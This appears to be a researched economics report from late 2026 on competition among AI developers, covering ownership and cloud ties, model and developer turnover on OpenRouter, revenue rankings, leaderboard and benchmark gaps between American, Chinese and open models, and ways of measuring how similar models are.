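Google owns 13.4 per cent of Anthropic but cannot direct it by voting, because its shares carry no votes. Anthropic gave its founders' company 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, while a separate trust can elect a majority of the board. In *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, Siegler (2026) sees such stakes as hedges that pay off if the investor's own models fail. They also slightly reduce what the investor gains by competing with the company it partly owns. If Google wins a customer who would have brought Anthropic $100 in profit, Google loses $13.40 through its stake, plus whatever it would have earned from renting Anthropic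 the computers to serve that customer. Google still has good reason to compete for the customer, and its stake gives Anthropic no similar reason to hold back.

Anthropic is still a separate competitor from Google and Amazon, and its supply contracts with them may matter more than their shares in it. It has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the computing power. Cloud companies' marketplaces brought in about 44 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, up from 11 per cent in 2023. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that these arrangements let the cloud companies see its prices and commercial terms, and that they may put their own computing needs first.

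OpenAI is similarly tied to Microsoft. *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026) reports that Microsoft recorded that amount in revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026. OpenAI's quarterly revenue rose from roughly $3.4 billion to $6.8 billion over that period, so Microsoft may have received more from OpenAI than OpenAI received from its customers.

### Leading models last a few months

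Demirer and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on turnover. They collected daily token counts for January to December 2025 from OpenRouter's public pages, including old copies in the Internet Archive. They added Azure records of which models each firm used between July 2023 and June 2025, and benchmark scores from Artificial Analysis. Their 2026 version, in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, uses only the OpenRouter data and reaches the same conclusions about prices and turnover.

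The leading model typically kept its place for only a few months. The ten most used models of December 2025 had about 60 per cent of tokens that month, up from about 30 per cent in September and none in February, before any of them came out.

Much of this turnover involved developers replacing their own models. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose, while use of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash hardly changed. The fall of Claude 3.5 Sonnet would count toward a displacement rate for models but not toward one for developers. A company that replaced its best-selling model every four months could cause three changes of leading model a year without losing first place.

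The leading developer also changed, although less often. Anthropic, Google and xAI each held first place at some point. Anthropic reached 50 per cent of tokens in early 2025, Google passed 40 per cent by the middle of the year, and xAI took a large share from both after releasing Grok Code Fast 1 in late August.

In a market growing this fast, a developer can lose share, and even first place, while keeping its customers and selling more than ever. Demirer and colleagues saw no immediate drop in the use of other models when Grok Code Fast 1 was released, and Gemini 2.0 Flash also seemed to expand the market. These comparisons cover about 20 days on either side of a release, so they could miss slower switching. An unrelated event, such as a large new customer joining OpenRouter, could also distort them.

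In 2025, the number of models that had ever appeared on OpenRouter rose from 253 to 651, and the number of developers from 43 to 85. Nearly all the new developers offered open models, so entry was easy in the part of the market where anyone can copy the product. The number of developers with closed models, which only the developer and its chosen partners can run, had remained at ten since April.

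### Cheap models and loyal buyers

The lowest price for a model about as capable as GPT-4 fell roughly a thousandfold in two years. By comparison, long-distance phone calls became about 90 per cent cheaper over 15 years after deregulation, according to the journal version, as quoted in asator's German newsletter article *LLMs werden radikal billiger*. Demirer and colleagues attribute the fall in AI prices to more efficient models, better hardware and competition.

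Yet the average price customers paid hardly changed in 2025, staying near $1 per million input tokens and between $2 and $4 per million output tokens, because buyers moved to better models as these became affordable. In January, the median token came from a model scoring 0.30 on the Artificial Analysis index. By the end of the year, it came from one scoring 0.44.

Developers of closed models rarely cut the price of an existing model. Weighted by usage, the prices of closed models changed in 0.9 per cent of weeks, compared with 10.5 per cent for open models, which many competing companies host. New closed models usually cost about as much as the ones they replaced, so in 2025 these developers seem to have competed mainly on quality. That may have changed in 2026, since The Straits Times credits "aggressive price cuts" with helping OpenAI regain momentum.

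Open models cost about 90 per cent less than closed ones with similar benchmark scores. Even so, the working paper's monthly figures show that their share of tokens rose only from 25 per cent in January 2025 to 45 per cent in August, then fell back to 25 per cent in December. The paper's introduction says the share stayed below 30 per cent, which is not quite right for 2025 and badly out of date for 2026, when Chinese open models alone reached about 66 per cent. The price gap may therefore have attracted customers only once open models were good enough, though benchmarks do not measure other things buyers care about, such as privacy and support.

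Demirer and colleagues could not measure how readily buyers switch between developers when prices change. But they compared companies hosting the same open model and found that a 1 per cent higher price went with about 1.1 per cent fewer tokens, a surprisingly weak response for identical models. Differences in the hosts' speed and reliability may partly explain this, and OpenRouter's software sometimes chooses the host for the customer.

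No model was the most popular for everything, and usage was more concentrated within each kind of task than overall. The index was close to 8,000 for translation and between 3,000 and 5,000 for programming, health and marketing. If a market has two equally large uses, for example, and a different developer has all the customers in each, the index is 10,000 within each use but 5,000 for the whole market. There could therefore be near-monopolies in particular uses even though the overall index was only 1,149 in July 2026, although Demirer and colleagues caution that their categories are not necessarily separate markets.

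The Azure records also suggest that firms rely heavily on one model. The share of firms using only one model in a given month fell from over 75 per cent in mid-2023 to just over 50 per cent in mid-2025. But most firms using several models still gave more than 90 per cent of their usage to one of them, which looks more like experimenting with the others than dividing work among them. These figures are a poor measure of loyalty to a developer, because OpenAI's models were the only widely used ones on Azure at the time, and many firms using two models were probably using two of OpenAI's.

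### What OpenRouter leaves out

OpenRouter warns that its data exclude direct connections to AI developers. The data also exclude customers who buy through a cloud company, people who use consumer apps such as ChatGPT, and most large firms. According to Demirer and colleagues, OpenRouter's customers are mainly app developers, and disproportionately young companies. Programming accounted for nearly half of recent tokens, and role-play for about 15 per cent.

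OpenRouter is also so small that a developer could lose first place there without any visible effect on its financial results. The platform processed a little over 100 trillion tokens in 2025, about as many as Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry handled in the second quarter of that year. At the average prices above, OpenRouter's tokens would have cost between $100 million and $400 million, while OpenAI's revenue was about $3.4 billion in a single quarter of 2025.

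Longpre and colleagues decided against using OpenRouter to measure the popularity of open models. They thought that its users and selection of models were too limited, and that its figures were biased towards models whose developers offer no other way to access them. They used data from Hugging Face instead, which cannot record any use of closed models. Its download counts also don't show how much an open model is used, since a company may download it once and run it many times.

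Despite these limits, OpenRouter is still useful because it is one of the few places where outsiders can watch customers choose among nearly all developers. Changes in those choices may be an early sign of what start-ups prefer.

### Three rankings, three sets of leaders

Calculating a displacement rate for AI developers requires ranking them, and revenue is the closest match to the sales data that economists use for other industries. Only OpenAI and Anthropic have suitable figures, because Google's results combine its models with the rest of its business. We can calculate revenue for earlier quarters from the third-quarter figures and reported growth rates. Anthropic's year-over-year growth rate comes from 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's revenue surged 1,127% year over year in Q3 2026* (2026).

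| Quarter | OpenAI's revenue | Anthropic's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | about $3.4 billion | about $1.4 billion |
| April–June 2026 | about $6.8 billion | about $11.6 billion |
| July–September 2026 | $10 billion | $16.8 billion |

Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue at some point between autumn 2025 and summer 2026. 凤凰网's *消息称OpenAI今年Q3营收首次达百亿美元，环比大增近50%* (2026) notes that the two companies have counted revenue differently, but this probably doesn't explain why Anthropic moved ahead. We would have to leave out almost all of Anthropic's sales through cloud marketplaces to bring its latest quarterly revenue down to OpenAI's.

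The revenue ranking of Anthropic and OpenAI could change again soon. On 26 November, Parekh put Anthropic's annual run rate (current revenue projected over a full year) at $81 billion and OpenAI's at about $70 billion. OpenAI's had been about $50 billion at the end of September.

Ranking by revenue therefore gives one change of leader in a year. Olmstead-Rumsey finds that about 9 per cent of US industries have a new largest firm each year. We would expect a change in AI if its leaders were unusually likely to be displaced, but one would also happen about one year in eleven in an ordinary industry. There is no sign that either company left the top two, although Google's missing figures make even that uncertain.

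The leading developer by OpenRouter tokens changed at least twice in 2025, from Anthropic to Google and then to xAI. Closed models, mostly American, had about 75 per cent of tokens in December 2025, but by July 2026 all American developers together had 33 per cent.

Leaderboards show a different pattern. On the index that Demirer and colleagues use, OpenAI had the top model from late 2022 until 2024, when Anthropic and then Google briefly took the lead before OpenAI regained it with o1. The leading developer therefore changed three times in about two years. The leader also depends on the test used. In late November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had the same model score, 174, in Parekh's comparison, while Google led Arena's main ranking that week.

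### Three exits in 32 chances

Following the top four developers instead of only the top one gives more data, but still not much. Suppose we rank developers by usage every quarter for two years. Four leaders over eight quarters give 32 leader-quarters, each a chance for one leader to drop out of the top four. If three do, the displacement rate is 3/32, or about 9 per cent a quarter.

The 95 per cent confidence interval for the quarterly exit rate runs from about 2 to 25 per cent. If the true rate were 2 per cent, the chance of seeing three or more exits would be about one in 40. If it were 25 per cent, the chance of seeing three or fewer would be about the same. If no developer returned, a rate of 2 per cent would remove 28 per cent of leaders over four years, and a rate of 25 per cent would remove 99 per cent. The three observed exits are therefore compatible with both fairly stable leadership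 and almost complete turnover.

This interval assumes that the 32 observations are independent, which they are not. Mostly the same few companies would appear repeatedly, as in Bessen's figures for banks, and one successful release could push out two of them. A developer that alternates between fourth and fifth place could also produce several exits by itself. If the 32 observations were only as informative as eight independent ones, with one exit among them, the interval would run from below 1 to about 53 per cent.

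An economy-wide rate largely avoids this problem because it averages over hundreds of industries. With 300 industries there are 1,200 leaders, and if 120 of them drop out, the rate is 10 per cent, with an interval of roughly 8 to 12 per cent. The observations are also closer to independent, since a new supermarket chain does not usually affect which firms lead in steel or insurance. Mergers and odd rankings still cause errors, but a few of them barely change the average.

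AI is a single industry, so we can only add observations of its top four by waiting. Estimating a rate of 9 per cent a quarter to within two percentage points would take about 816 independent leader-quarters, or 51 years with four leaders. Treating OpenRouter's 12 categories of use as separate markets would add leaders sooner, but would provide much less information than 12 separate industries. Google led just over half of the categories in December 2025, and one popular release can change the leader in several at once.

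## Is the gap at the frontier closing, and do developers keep different strengths?

There are too few leading AI developers to estimate a precise displacement rate, but we can measure the gap between their models at any time, though the result depends on the test. On Arena, where visitors vote for the better chat answer, the followers have come much closer to the leader since 2024. On harder tests, the leading American models are close together, while the best Chinese and open models are well behind. Developers keep some strengths and weaknesses, although these have become less pronounced.

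Raman and colleagues studied the gap at the frontier and developers' different strengths together. They built a theoretical model of developers competing to win comparisons, then looked for similar patterns in data from Arena and OpenRouter.

### A contest over several capabilities

In the model, developers divide costly effort among capabilities such as coding and writing. Effort could mean money, computing power or researchers' time. Developer *i* wants the highest possible payoff:

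payoff(*i*) = average over all rivals *j* of [Σ *w*(*k*) × σ(θ(*i*, *k*) − θ(*j*, *k*))] − *c*(total effort of *i*)

A developer's payoff is its average win rate minus *c*, the cost of the effort needed to achieve it. The sum covers every capability *k*. θ(*i*, *k*) is how good developer *i*'s model is at capability *k*, and *w*(*k*) is the weight that comparisons give to that capability. σ turns a lead over a rival into a probability of winning a comparison, much as Arena's formula does.

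In the model, each developer has its own production function, which determines how much capability it gets from its effort. Developers care only about how often they win. They get no bonus for coming first and no revenue from customers, so the model leaves out much of real competition.

The contest has a stable outcome if returns to effort diminish quickly enough and voters are somewhat inconsistent. If voters almost always chose the slightly better model, a little extra effort would win nearly every comparison. The trailing developer would then want to overtake its rival, so no set of choices would be stable.

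### How profiles converge or stay apart

Two developers with the same production function face the same choices, so one stable outcome is that they choose the same strategy and end up with identical capability profiles. Developers with similar production functions will have similar profiles, as long as small differences in method don't cause large changes in strategy.

Comparative advantage keeps developers' strengths different. In one of the paper's examples, two capabilities, say coding and writing, count equally, and each developer gets four times as much from effort on its speciality as its rival would. The coding specialist puts one unit of effort into coding and none into writing, and the writing specialist does the reverse. Each wins two-thirds of comparisons in its own speciality and a third in the other, or half overall. Neither gains by branching out, because the benefit from the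 first bit of effort on the rival's speciality would be worth only half that effort.

If both developers instead have the better method for both capabilities, the same formula implies that each will put 1.25 units of effort into coding and 1.25 into writing, so their profiles become identical. Each still wins half of its comparisons but puts in two and a half times as much effort as before. In this example at least, competition is more intense between developers with the same strengths.

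Developers with very different methods can also end up with nearly the same profile. In another example, writing has a weight of 35 per cent and coding 65 per cent. Imagine two kinds of effort, such as collecting better training data and having the model practise by trial and error. One developer gets most of its coding ability from practice and the other gets it from data. Because coding counts for more, each puts all its effort into whichever method improves coding:

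| | Effort on data | Effort on practice | Writing ability | Coding ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer 1 | 0 | 0.545 | 0.022 | 0.326 |
| Developer 2 | 0.518 | 0 | 0.021 | 0.292 |

The developers' capabilities have a similarity score of 0.99999, although the developers share no methods. Similar profiles are therefore poor evidence that developers have copied each other or use the same techniques, since they may only be aiming for the same score.

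### Catching up with a moving leader

Diminishing returns help laggards because the early improvements in a capability take the least effort. A developer that is behind in maths can still make those improvements, while the leader has only harder ones left. Raman and colleagues show that gaps must eventually vanish if laggards keep closing at least a fixed share of them and if returns to further effort fall towards zero for everyone.

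The second condition matters a lot. Suppose a developer starts 100 points behind the leader and closes 40 per cent of the gap each period. If the leader also gains 10 points per period, the gap shrinks towards 25 points and stays there, because 40 per cent of 25 is 10. The gap disappears only if the leader's gains also shrink towards zero.

Gains at the frontier have not shrunk so far, at least on Epoch AI's capability index. The highest score has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first models trained to reason at length. Developers have presumably spent more each year to keep this pace, so the return on each dollar may well be falling. But as long as the leader keeps improving, we should expect followers to settle some distance behind rather than catch up.

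### What remains after removing overall strength

To see whether real developers show these patterns, Raman and colleagues used Arena ratings from March 2024 to September 2026, which cover 422 models from 59 organisations. They used the eight of Arena's 28 categories that were available throughout this period: coding, maths, hard prompts, instruction following, creative writing, longer queries, multi-turn conversations, and English. They represented each developer by its highest-rated model at the time.

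Before comparing profiles, they split every rating into parts:

rating = general average + developer's overall strength + category's general level + remainder

Suppose one developer scores 1,500 in coding and 1,460 in writing, while another scores 1,420 and 1,400. The first developer is 70 points better on average, and coding scores are 30 points higher on average than writing scores. From these averages alone, we would expect the first developer to score 1,495 in coding and 1,465 in writing. Its remainders are +5 and −5, and the other developer's are −5 and +5. The second developer is worse at both tasks but relatively stronger in writing.

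The average similarity score between developers' remainders was −0.048. When Raman and colleagues shuffled the remainders at random among developers, it was −0.051, almost the same. They conclude there is little evidence of a common profile.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the method could hardly have detected a pattern shared by all developers. The remainders in each category add up to zero across developers, so they cannot all be positive or all be negative. With 20 developers whose profiles were equally pronounced, the average similarity would have to be −1/19, or about −0.053, however alike their models were. If every developer's model became much better at coding than at writing, the calculation would treat coding as an easier category and remove the shared pattern.

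The size of the remainders is more informative because it shrinks when developers' profiles converge. The remainders grew at first and then shrank, both among the 14 developers present in every quarter and among all developers. So the profiles have probably become more alike recently, though differences remain.

Some developers resemble each other more than chance would suggest. Raman and colleagues pick out four groups, each of which also contains other developers:

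| Developers | Relatively strong in | Relatively weak in |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic | instruction following, longer queries | English |
| Google, Meta | creative writing, conversations with several turns | coding, maths |
| IBM, Microsoft | maths | creative writing, conversations with several turns |
| Nvidia, Amazon | English, coding | creative writing |

"Weak" here is relative to the developer's own average. OpenAI's models could be weak in English by this measure and still write better English than most others.

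Some of these strengths and weaknesses last, but most combinations of developer and category show no lasting advantage or disadvantage. In 29 of the 104 combinations, the remainder had the same sign in all 11 quarters. Anthropic was always relatively weak in English, for example, and Cohere was always relatively strong in creative writing. Because a developer's best model often stays the same for several quarters, some combinations would keep their sign by luck. We would expect about 13 to do so if developers replaced their best model only every three quarters or so, compared with none if each quarter's sign were an independent coin toss. The observed 29 is higher than either number, so some of the persistence is real.

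### Weak spots improve most

Raman and colleagues also examined 106 cases, across 12 developers, in which a developer's new model replaced its previous best. When the old model was 10 points further behind the best rival in a category, the new model improved by 4.8 points more in that category. The relationship was positive for 10 of the 12 developers and strongest for those with weaker models.

This might be an illusion caused by regression to the mean. If a model is rated too low in maths by chance, the gap looks large, and the next model's rating will look like a big improvement even if it is no better. To check, Raman and colleagues took 116,257 votes from April to July 2025, split them at random into halves and rated the same models separately on each half. Models that were 10 points further behind in one half appeared to improve by about 1 extra point in the other, although nothing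 had changed. The researchers' main estimate already corrects for voting noise, and noise seems too small to explain the rest.

However, luck can affect training as well as voting. A training run can produce a model that is unusually bad at maths, in which case the rating is accurate but the developer's next model will probably do better anyway. Suppose a developer's true gap in maths varies at random around an average of 60 points. After a gap of 80, the next one will probably be nearer 60, which looks like catching up by about 20 points. After a gap of 40, the gap will probably widen. Each extra 10 points of gap would then be associated with about 10 points more improvement, even though the average gap never shrank. The calculation compares each developer's gaps in a category mainly with its own other gaps in that category, so it cannot easily separate this pattern from lasting progress.

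The role of rivals is also doubtful. When Raman and colleagues separated the effect of a developer's own weakness from the effect of its best rival's strength, a stronger rival did not predict a better new model. Developers seem to fix what they are bad at, which they might do without any competition.

### Closer on Arena

The gaps between models are better evidence of crowding. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gaps between Arena's top-ranked model and its tenth-, twentieth- and fiftieth-ranked models narrowed by 53, 61 and 66 per cent, respectively.

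Some of this would happen as Arena listed more models, even if no developer caught up. The tenth-best model is in the top 10% of 100 models but the top 2.5% of 400. A single developer can also fill several places with versions of one model, so Raman and colleagues counted developers instead of models. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader rose 2.4-fold, though it could rise just because more developers entered.

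Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* avoids most of these problems by comparing only the highest-rated models. In the previous year's edition, the top four models spanned about 97 rating points. In March 2026, the best models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 22 points. Voters would have preferred the first of the four to the last about 64 per cent of the time with the earlier gap, and 53 per cent with the later one.

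Usage spread out over a similar period, and many buyers evidently do not insist on the best model. Between January 2025 and August 2026, the effective number of developers on OpenRouter grew by a factor of 2.7 and the effective number of models by a factor of 2.4. Models within 150 points of Arena's leader received 70 per cent of tokens. Raman and colleagues could match only 71 per cent of tokens to a model that Arena had rated, and they counted the rest as further from the leader, so nearly all the matched usage went to models within 150 points. That is a generous limit, since voters would prefer the leader to a model that far behind about 70 per cent of the time.

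### Other estimates disagree

Comparisons between countries, or between closed and open models, give conflicting results. Stanford HAI says the performance gap between American and Chinese models has "effectively closed". ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, put the gap at 6 per cent in June 2026, down from 9 per cent in May and 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 per cent.

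According to Epoch AI, American developers have built every model at the frontier since 2023. Another Epoch AI analysis found that open models fell slightly further behind closed ones in 2026. When Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its Intelligence Index in late October, the gap between closed and open models on it quadrupled. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026), an essay by a Chinese AI entrepreneur, points out that no Chinese model was in the top ten by early December.

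| Source | Period | Models compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI | March 2026 | US and Chinese, on Arena | 39 points |
| Stanford HAI | March 2026 | closed and open, on Arena | 49 points |
| Epoch AI | since 2023 | US and Chinese | 7 months on average (range 4–14) |
| Epoch AI | January–May 2026 | closed and open | 8 points, or about 4 months |
| Artificial Analysis | before the October 2026 rebuild | closed and open | 3 points |
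| Artificial Analysis | after the rebuild | closed and open | 12 points |
| 祁 | December 2026 | US and Chinese, on the rebuilt index | 18 points |

The points in this table come from three different scales, so an 8-point gap on one cannot be compared directly with a 39-point gap on another. Converting the gaps to percentages does not help, because Arena's ratings have no natural zero. Stanford HAI expresses the 39-point gap on Arena as 2.7 per cent, but adding 1,000 points to every rating would shrink it to 1.6 per cent with no change in the votes. The win rate is easier to interpret, as a 39-point lead means that voters prefer the American model about 56 per cent of the time.

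Gaps in months are easier to picture, but their length depends on how they are measured. Kimi K2.6, an open model that the Chinese developer Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index. It beat OpenAI's GPT-5 (150.0), from August 2025, but not Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), from that November. Kimi's lag was eight months if measured from GPT-5 and five if measured from Gemini. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that measuring from the frontier model just below or just above the follower will overstate or understate the lag, and prefers to fit smooth trends.

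Epoch AI uses a lenient rule that counts an open model as matching an earlier frontier model unless the frontier model is significantly better, allowing for uncertainty in the scores. This gives the average lag of four months. Requiring the open model to score strictly higher gives six months. Dividing the 8-point gap by the frontier's pace of 14 points a year gives about seven months.

A model can also trail by only a few months and still score well below the leader. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives the example of GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model that scored 51 on an earlier version of the Artificial Analysis index, 3.4 months after OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached that level. But Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was already at 60, so GLM-5.2 was 9 points behind the leader.

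The lag between closed and open models does not seem to be shrinking. Epoch AI put the average lag at three months for January 2023 to October 2025, and four months for early 2026. Lags on particular skills are longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open models were six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities in October 2026, and about seven months behind at reasoning about furniture assembly in September. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the UK government's AI safety institute estimated the lag in cyber capabilities at four to seven months.

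### Harder tests, wider gaps

The largest disagreement is probably about which tasks to test. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 came within three points of Claude Fable 5 on its index, at about a third of the cost per task. The October version of the index added harder tests, including scientific research tasks and changes to real software that pass only if the project's maintainer would accept them. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had ranked fourth in the world on the previous version, scored 46 on the new one, while Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. 祁 reports that by December Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 65, while the best Chinese model, still Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47.

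In October the index's tests became both harder and more private, with 60 per cent of the index now using questions or answers that developers cannot see. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to public ones. We cannot tell how much each change contributed to the wider gap.

The physics test on the new index shows how much the choice of questions can affect the measured gap between models. The test began with 70 research-level questions, and Artificial Analysis removed the 30 that seven frontier models had solved on every attempt. On the remaining 40, GPT-6 Astra scored 72 per cent and Kimi K3.1 Pro 45 per cent, a gap of 27 points. If both models could also solve all 30 removed questions, they would score 84 and 69 per cent on the full set, a gap of 15 points.

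Tests on which models score near the maximum have the opposite effect, making gaps look smaller. If the leader scores 96 per cent and a follower 92 per cent, they look close, but the follower makes twice as many mistakes. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, because the best models had saturated it. An index that keeps such tests will show scores crowding together at the top whether or not the models are becoming equally capable.

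The harder tests widen the gaps among the leading American developers less than the gaps among lower-ranked developers. In late October, Google's best model was 8 points behind Anthropic's on the rebuilt index. By December, newer models from Google and OpenAI were each 3 points behind Anthropic's latest. Google's gap shrank by 5 points in under six weeks, which shows how much these gaps depend on who released a model most recently.

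The rebuilt index also offers better evidence of distinct strengths than the average similarity of Arena profiles. Six models from five developers lead its nine tests. Claude Opus 5.5 leads three and GPT-6 Astra two. Meta's Muse Wonder Full leads a test of reading long documents, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is far behind overall, leads a test of command-line work. A single win may be due to luck or targeted training, but a follower with no strengths of its own would be unlikely to lead any test.

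### Voters who cannot tell strong answers apart

Voting has a kind of ceiling too, because the better model's lead can shrink as both models answer more requests well. Suppose both models answer 70 per cent of requests so well that voters choose between them at random, and voters pick the better model 80 per cent of the time on the rest. The better model wins 59 per cent of votes, which gives it a rating lead of 63 points. If both models improve until voters choose at random on 90 per cent of requests, the better model wins 53 per cent of votes and its lead falls to 21 points, even though voters still pick it 80 per cent of the time on the remaining hard requests.

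This effect would also shrink the differences between developers' profiles, so it could explain part of the recent decline in specialisation on Arena. If it does, gaps should have narrowed less in coding and hard prompts, where strong answers are probably easier to tell apart, but Raman and colleagues report only the average across categories.

Weak models can still lose to strong ones on simple requests, so voters' limited ability to tell models apart is a less convincing explanation for the narrower gap to the fiftieth-ranked model. It probably explains a good deal of the narrowing near the top. The crowding is still real for someone who wants help with an email, because users will rarely switch over a difference they cannot see.

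### Choosing which model to submit

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) argues that privately testing model variants can distort Arena's ranking. According to Stanford HAI, the paper also found that developers have unequal access to Arena's data, and that extra Arena data can improve a model's results on Arena-style tests.

Picking the best of several variants can raise a model's Arena score by as much as the gaps between the top models. Suppose a developer tests ten equally good variants, and each score has a standard error of 5 points. The highest score will exceed the variants' true level by about 8 points on average, which is more than the 7-point lead of Arena's top model in November 2026. Fresh votes after release should remove the part of the score that is due to luck, but not the part that is due to Arena's voters really preferring that variant, even if it is no better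 at anything else.

Selective testing can make the gap at the frontier look wider or narrower. The gap looks wider if only the leaders test many variants, because their scores rise, and narrower if a follower does. In 2025, critics accused Meta of using specialised variants of Llama 4 to improve its ranking and suggested that it may have trained on test questions, which Meta disputed. We cannot correct the ranking without knowing how many variants each developer tested, but selective testing alone seems unlikely to have more than halved the gap to the tenth-ranked model.

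### Models that outsiders cannot test

Arena and the benchmark indices mostly compare models that customers can use, so they measure the public frontier. Epoch AI warns that leading closed developers do not always release their most capable models, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. For example, its data list Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician as unreleased, with no score. The true gap between closed and open models is therefore probably larger than the measured one.

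The real gap between a leading developer and a follower is larger than the public gap if the leader waits longer to release its finished models. If the leader waits five months and the follower waits one, a measured lag of four months means a real lag of eight. At the frontier's recent pace, the extra four months would be worth almost 5 points on Epoch AI's index. Outsiders rarely know these delays, and if the leader's delay grew, the public gap could shrink while the real gap widened.

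Release decisions also affect the measured gap between open models and the leader. Artificial Analysis counted Kimi K3.1 Pro as an open model in October, although Moonshot had not yet released its weights. The gap was 12 points with Kimi K3.1 Pro included, but the best model that anyone could download scored 32, which was 26 points behind the leader.

祁 suggests that the gap could keep growing. Chinese developers caught up quickly partly through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and American companies are now trying to prevent this. He thinks recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, may matter more. If a developer can use its unreleased models to speed up its research, its lead could grow, and the diminishing returns that let laggards catch up in Raman and colleagues' model might not hold. Public rankings would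 show this change only after the resulting models were released.

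## When do two general-purpose models count as similar products?

Whether two general-purpose models are similar depends on what we compare: the developers' descriptions of them, their strengths and weaknesses, the answers they give, or how readily customers switch between them. These comparisons can give different results. Customers can treat two models as interchangeable even when their capability profiles differ, and models that make the same mistakes can be sold to entirely different customers. Product descriptions are a reasonable place to start for most companies, but they are probably the least useful of these comparisons for AI developers.

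### Descriptions that fit every developer

A product similarity network works because most products have a specific use that their makers can describe, as film studios do with films and toymakers with toys. But buyers can apply language models to a "potentially unlimited range" of tasks, according to *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026). Every developer can truthfully say that its model codes, writes, translates and analyses data.

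If two developers' descriptions each use 200 distinct words and share 120 of them, their similarity score is 0.60, almost three times the cut-off that Hoberg and Phillips use to identify rivals. Most pairs of AI developers would probably score about as high, so the network would show that they all compete but not which of them compete most closely. Removing the words that most AI developers use wouldn't help much, because that would leave mainly product names and slogans.

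The same method could also miss real rivals. A translation company might use 100 different words to describe its business, while an AI developer uses 400 to cover everything its model can do. If they share 30 words, their score is 30/√(100 × 400), or 0.15, which is below the cut-off. The method would not count them as rivals even if the translation company lost all its customers to the AI developer.

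Another problem is that new marketing wording can alter the score even when neither model has changed. If two developers both describe their products with the words "assistant", "code", "write" and "analyse", the score is 1. If one of them then replaces "assistant" with "agent", the score falls to 0.75, and it returns to 1 when the other makes the same change a few months later. But we can't ignore new wording altogether, because it sometimes describes a real difference. Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, quotes OpenAI's announcement that GPT-5.1 was "warmer by default and more conversational", and finds that users care about tone.

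Embeddings would probably make the descriptions look even more alike, since they represent "coding" and "software engineering" as nearly the same thing. For patents, the choice between embeddings and word counts reversed the long-run trend. Comparing the models' answers through embeddings has a similar weakness, and Caoui decided against it because two answers to the same question are mostly about the same subject. A clear explanation of quantum computing and a rambling one can have almost the same embedding, although most readers would much prefer the clear one.

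### Same score, different mistakes

We can compare two models without relying on descriptions of them by giving both the same questions and checking which ones each gets wrong. Two models that each answer 80 out of 100 questions correctly get the same score whether they miss the same 20 questions or 20 different ones.

A measure called error consistency separates these cases. It starts with the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong. It then subtracts the share we would expect if their mistakes were unrelated, and divides by the largest possible excess:

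error consistency = (observed share − expected share) / (1 − expected share)

If two unrelated models each answer 80 per cent of questions correctly, we would expect both to be right on 64 per cent and both to be wrong on 4 per cent, for a combined share of 0.68.

| Mistakes | Both right | Only one right | Both wrong | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the same 20 questions | 80 | 0 | 20 | 1.00 |
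| Unrelated | 64 | 32 | 4 | 0.00 |
| On 20 different questions | 60 | 40 | 0 | −0.25 |

Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions and each gets some wrong. Somebody who could always recognise the better answer would get all 100 right by using both models if they fail on different questions, but would gain no correct answers from the second model if they fail on the same ones.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) point out that error consistency treats any two wrong answers as agreement, even when the models choose different ones. Their measure, CAPA, counts only matching answers as agreement. If two models fail on the same 20 of 100 four-option questions but never choose the same wrong answer, they score about 0.42 on CAPA and 1 on error consistency. CAPA can also use the probability that each model gives to every option.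 A model that slightly prefers option A and one that slightly prefers option B then count as similar, although their final answers differ.

### Accurate models share more mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They used results from two public leaderboards, Hugging Face's (349 models and 12,032 questions) and Stanford's Helm (71 models and 14,042 questions). On Helm, models chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

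When two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they came from the same company, by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face's leaderboard and 2.2 on Helm. On Helm, accuracy mattered far more than company. Two models from different companies gave the same wrong answer to about 60 per cent of the questions they both missed if both had average accuracy, and to about 74 per cent if both were one standard deviation more accurate than average. Goel and colleagues used CAPA to compare each of 130 models with similarly accurate ones from other developers, and also found that more accurate models were more similar.

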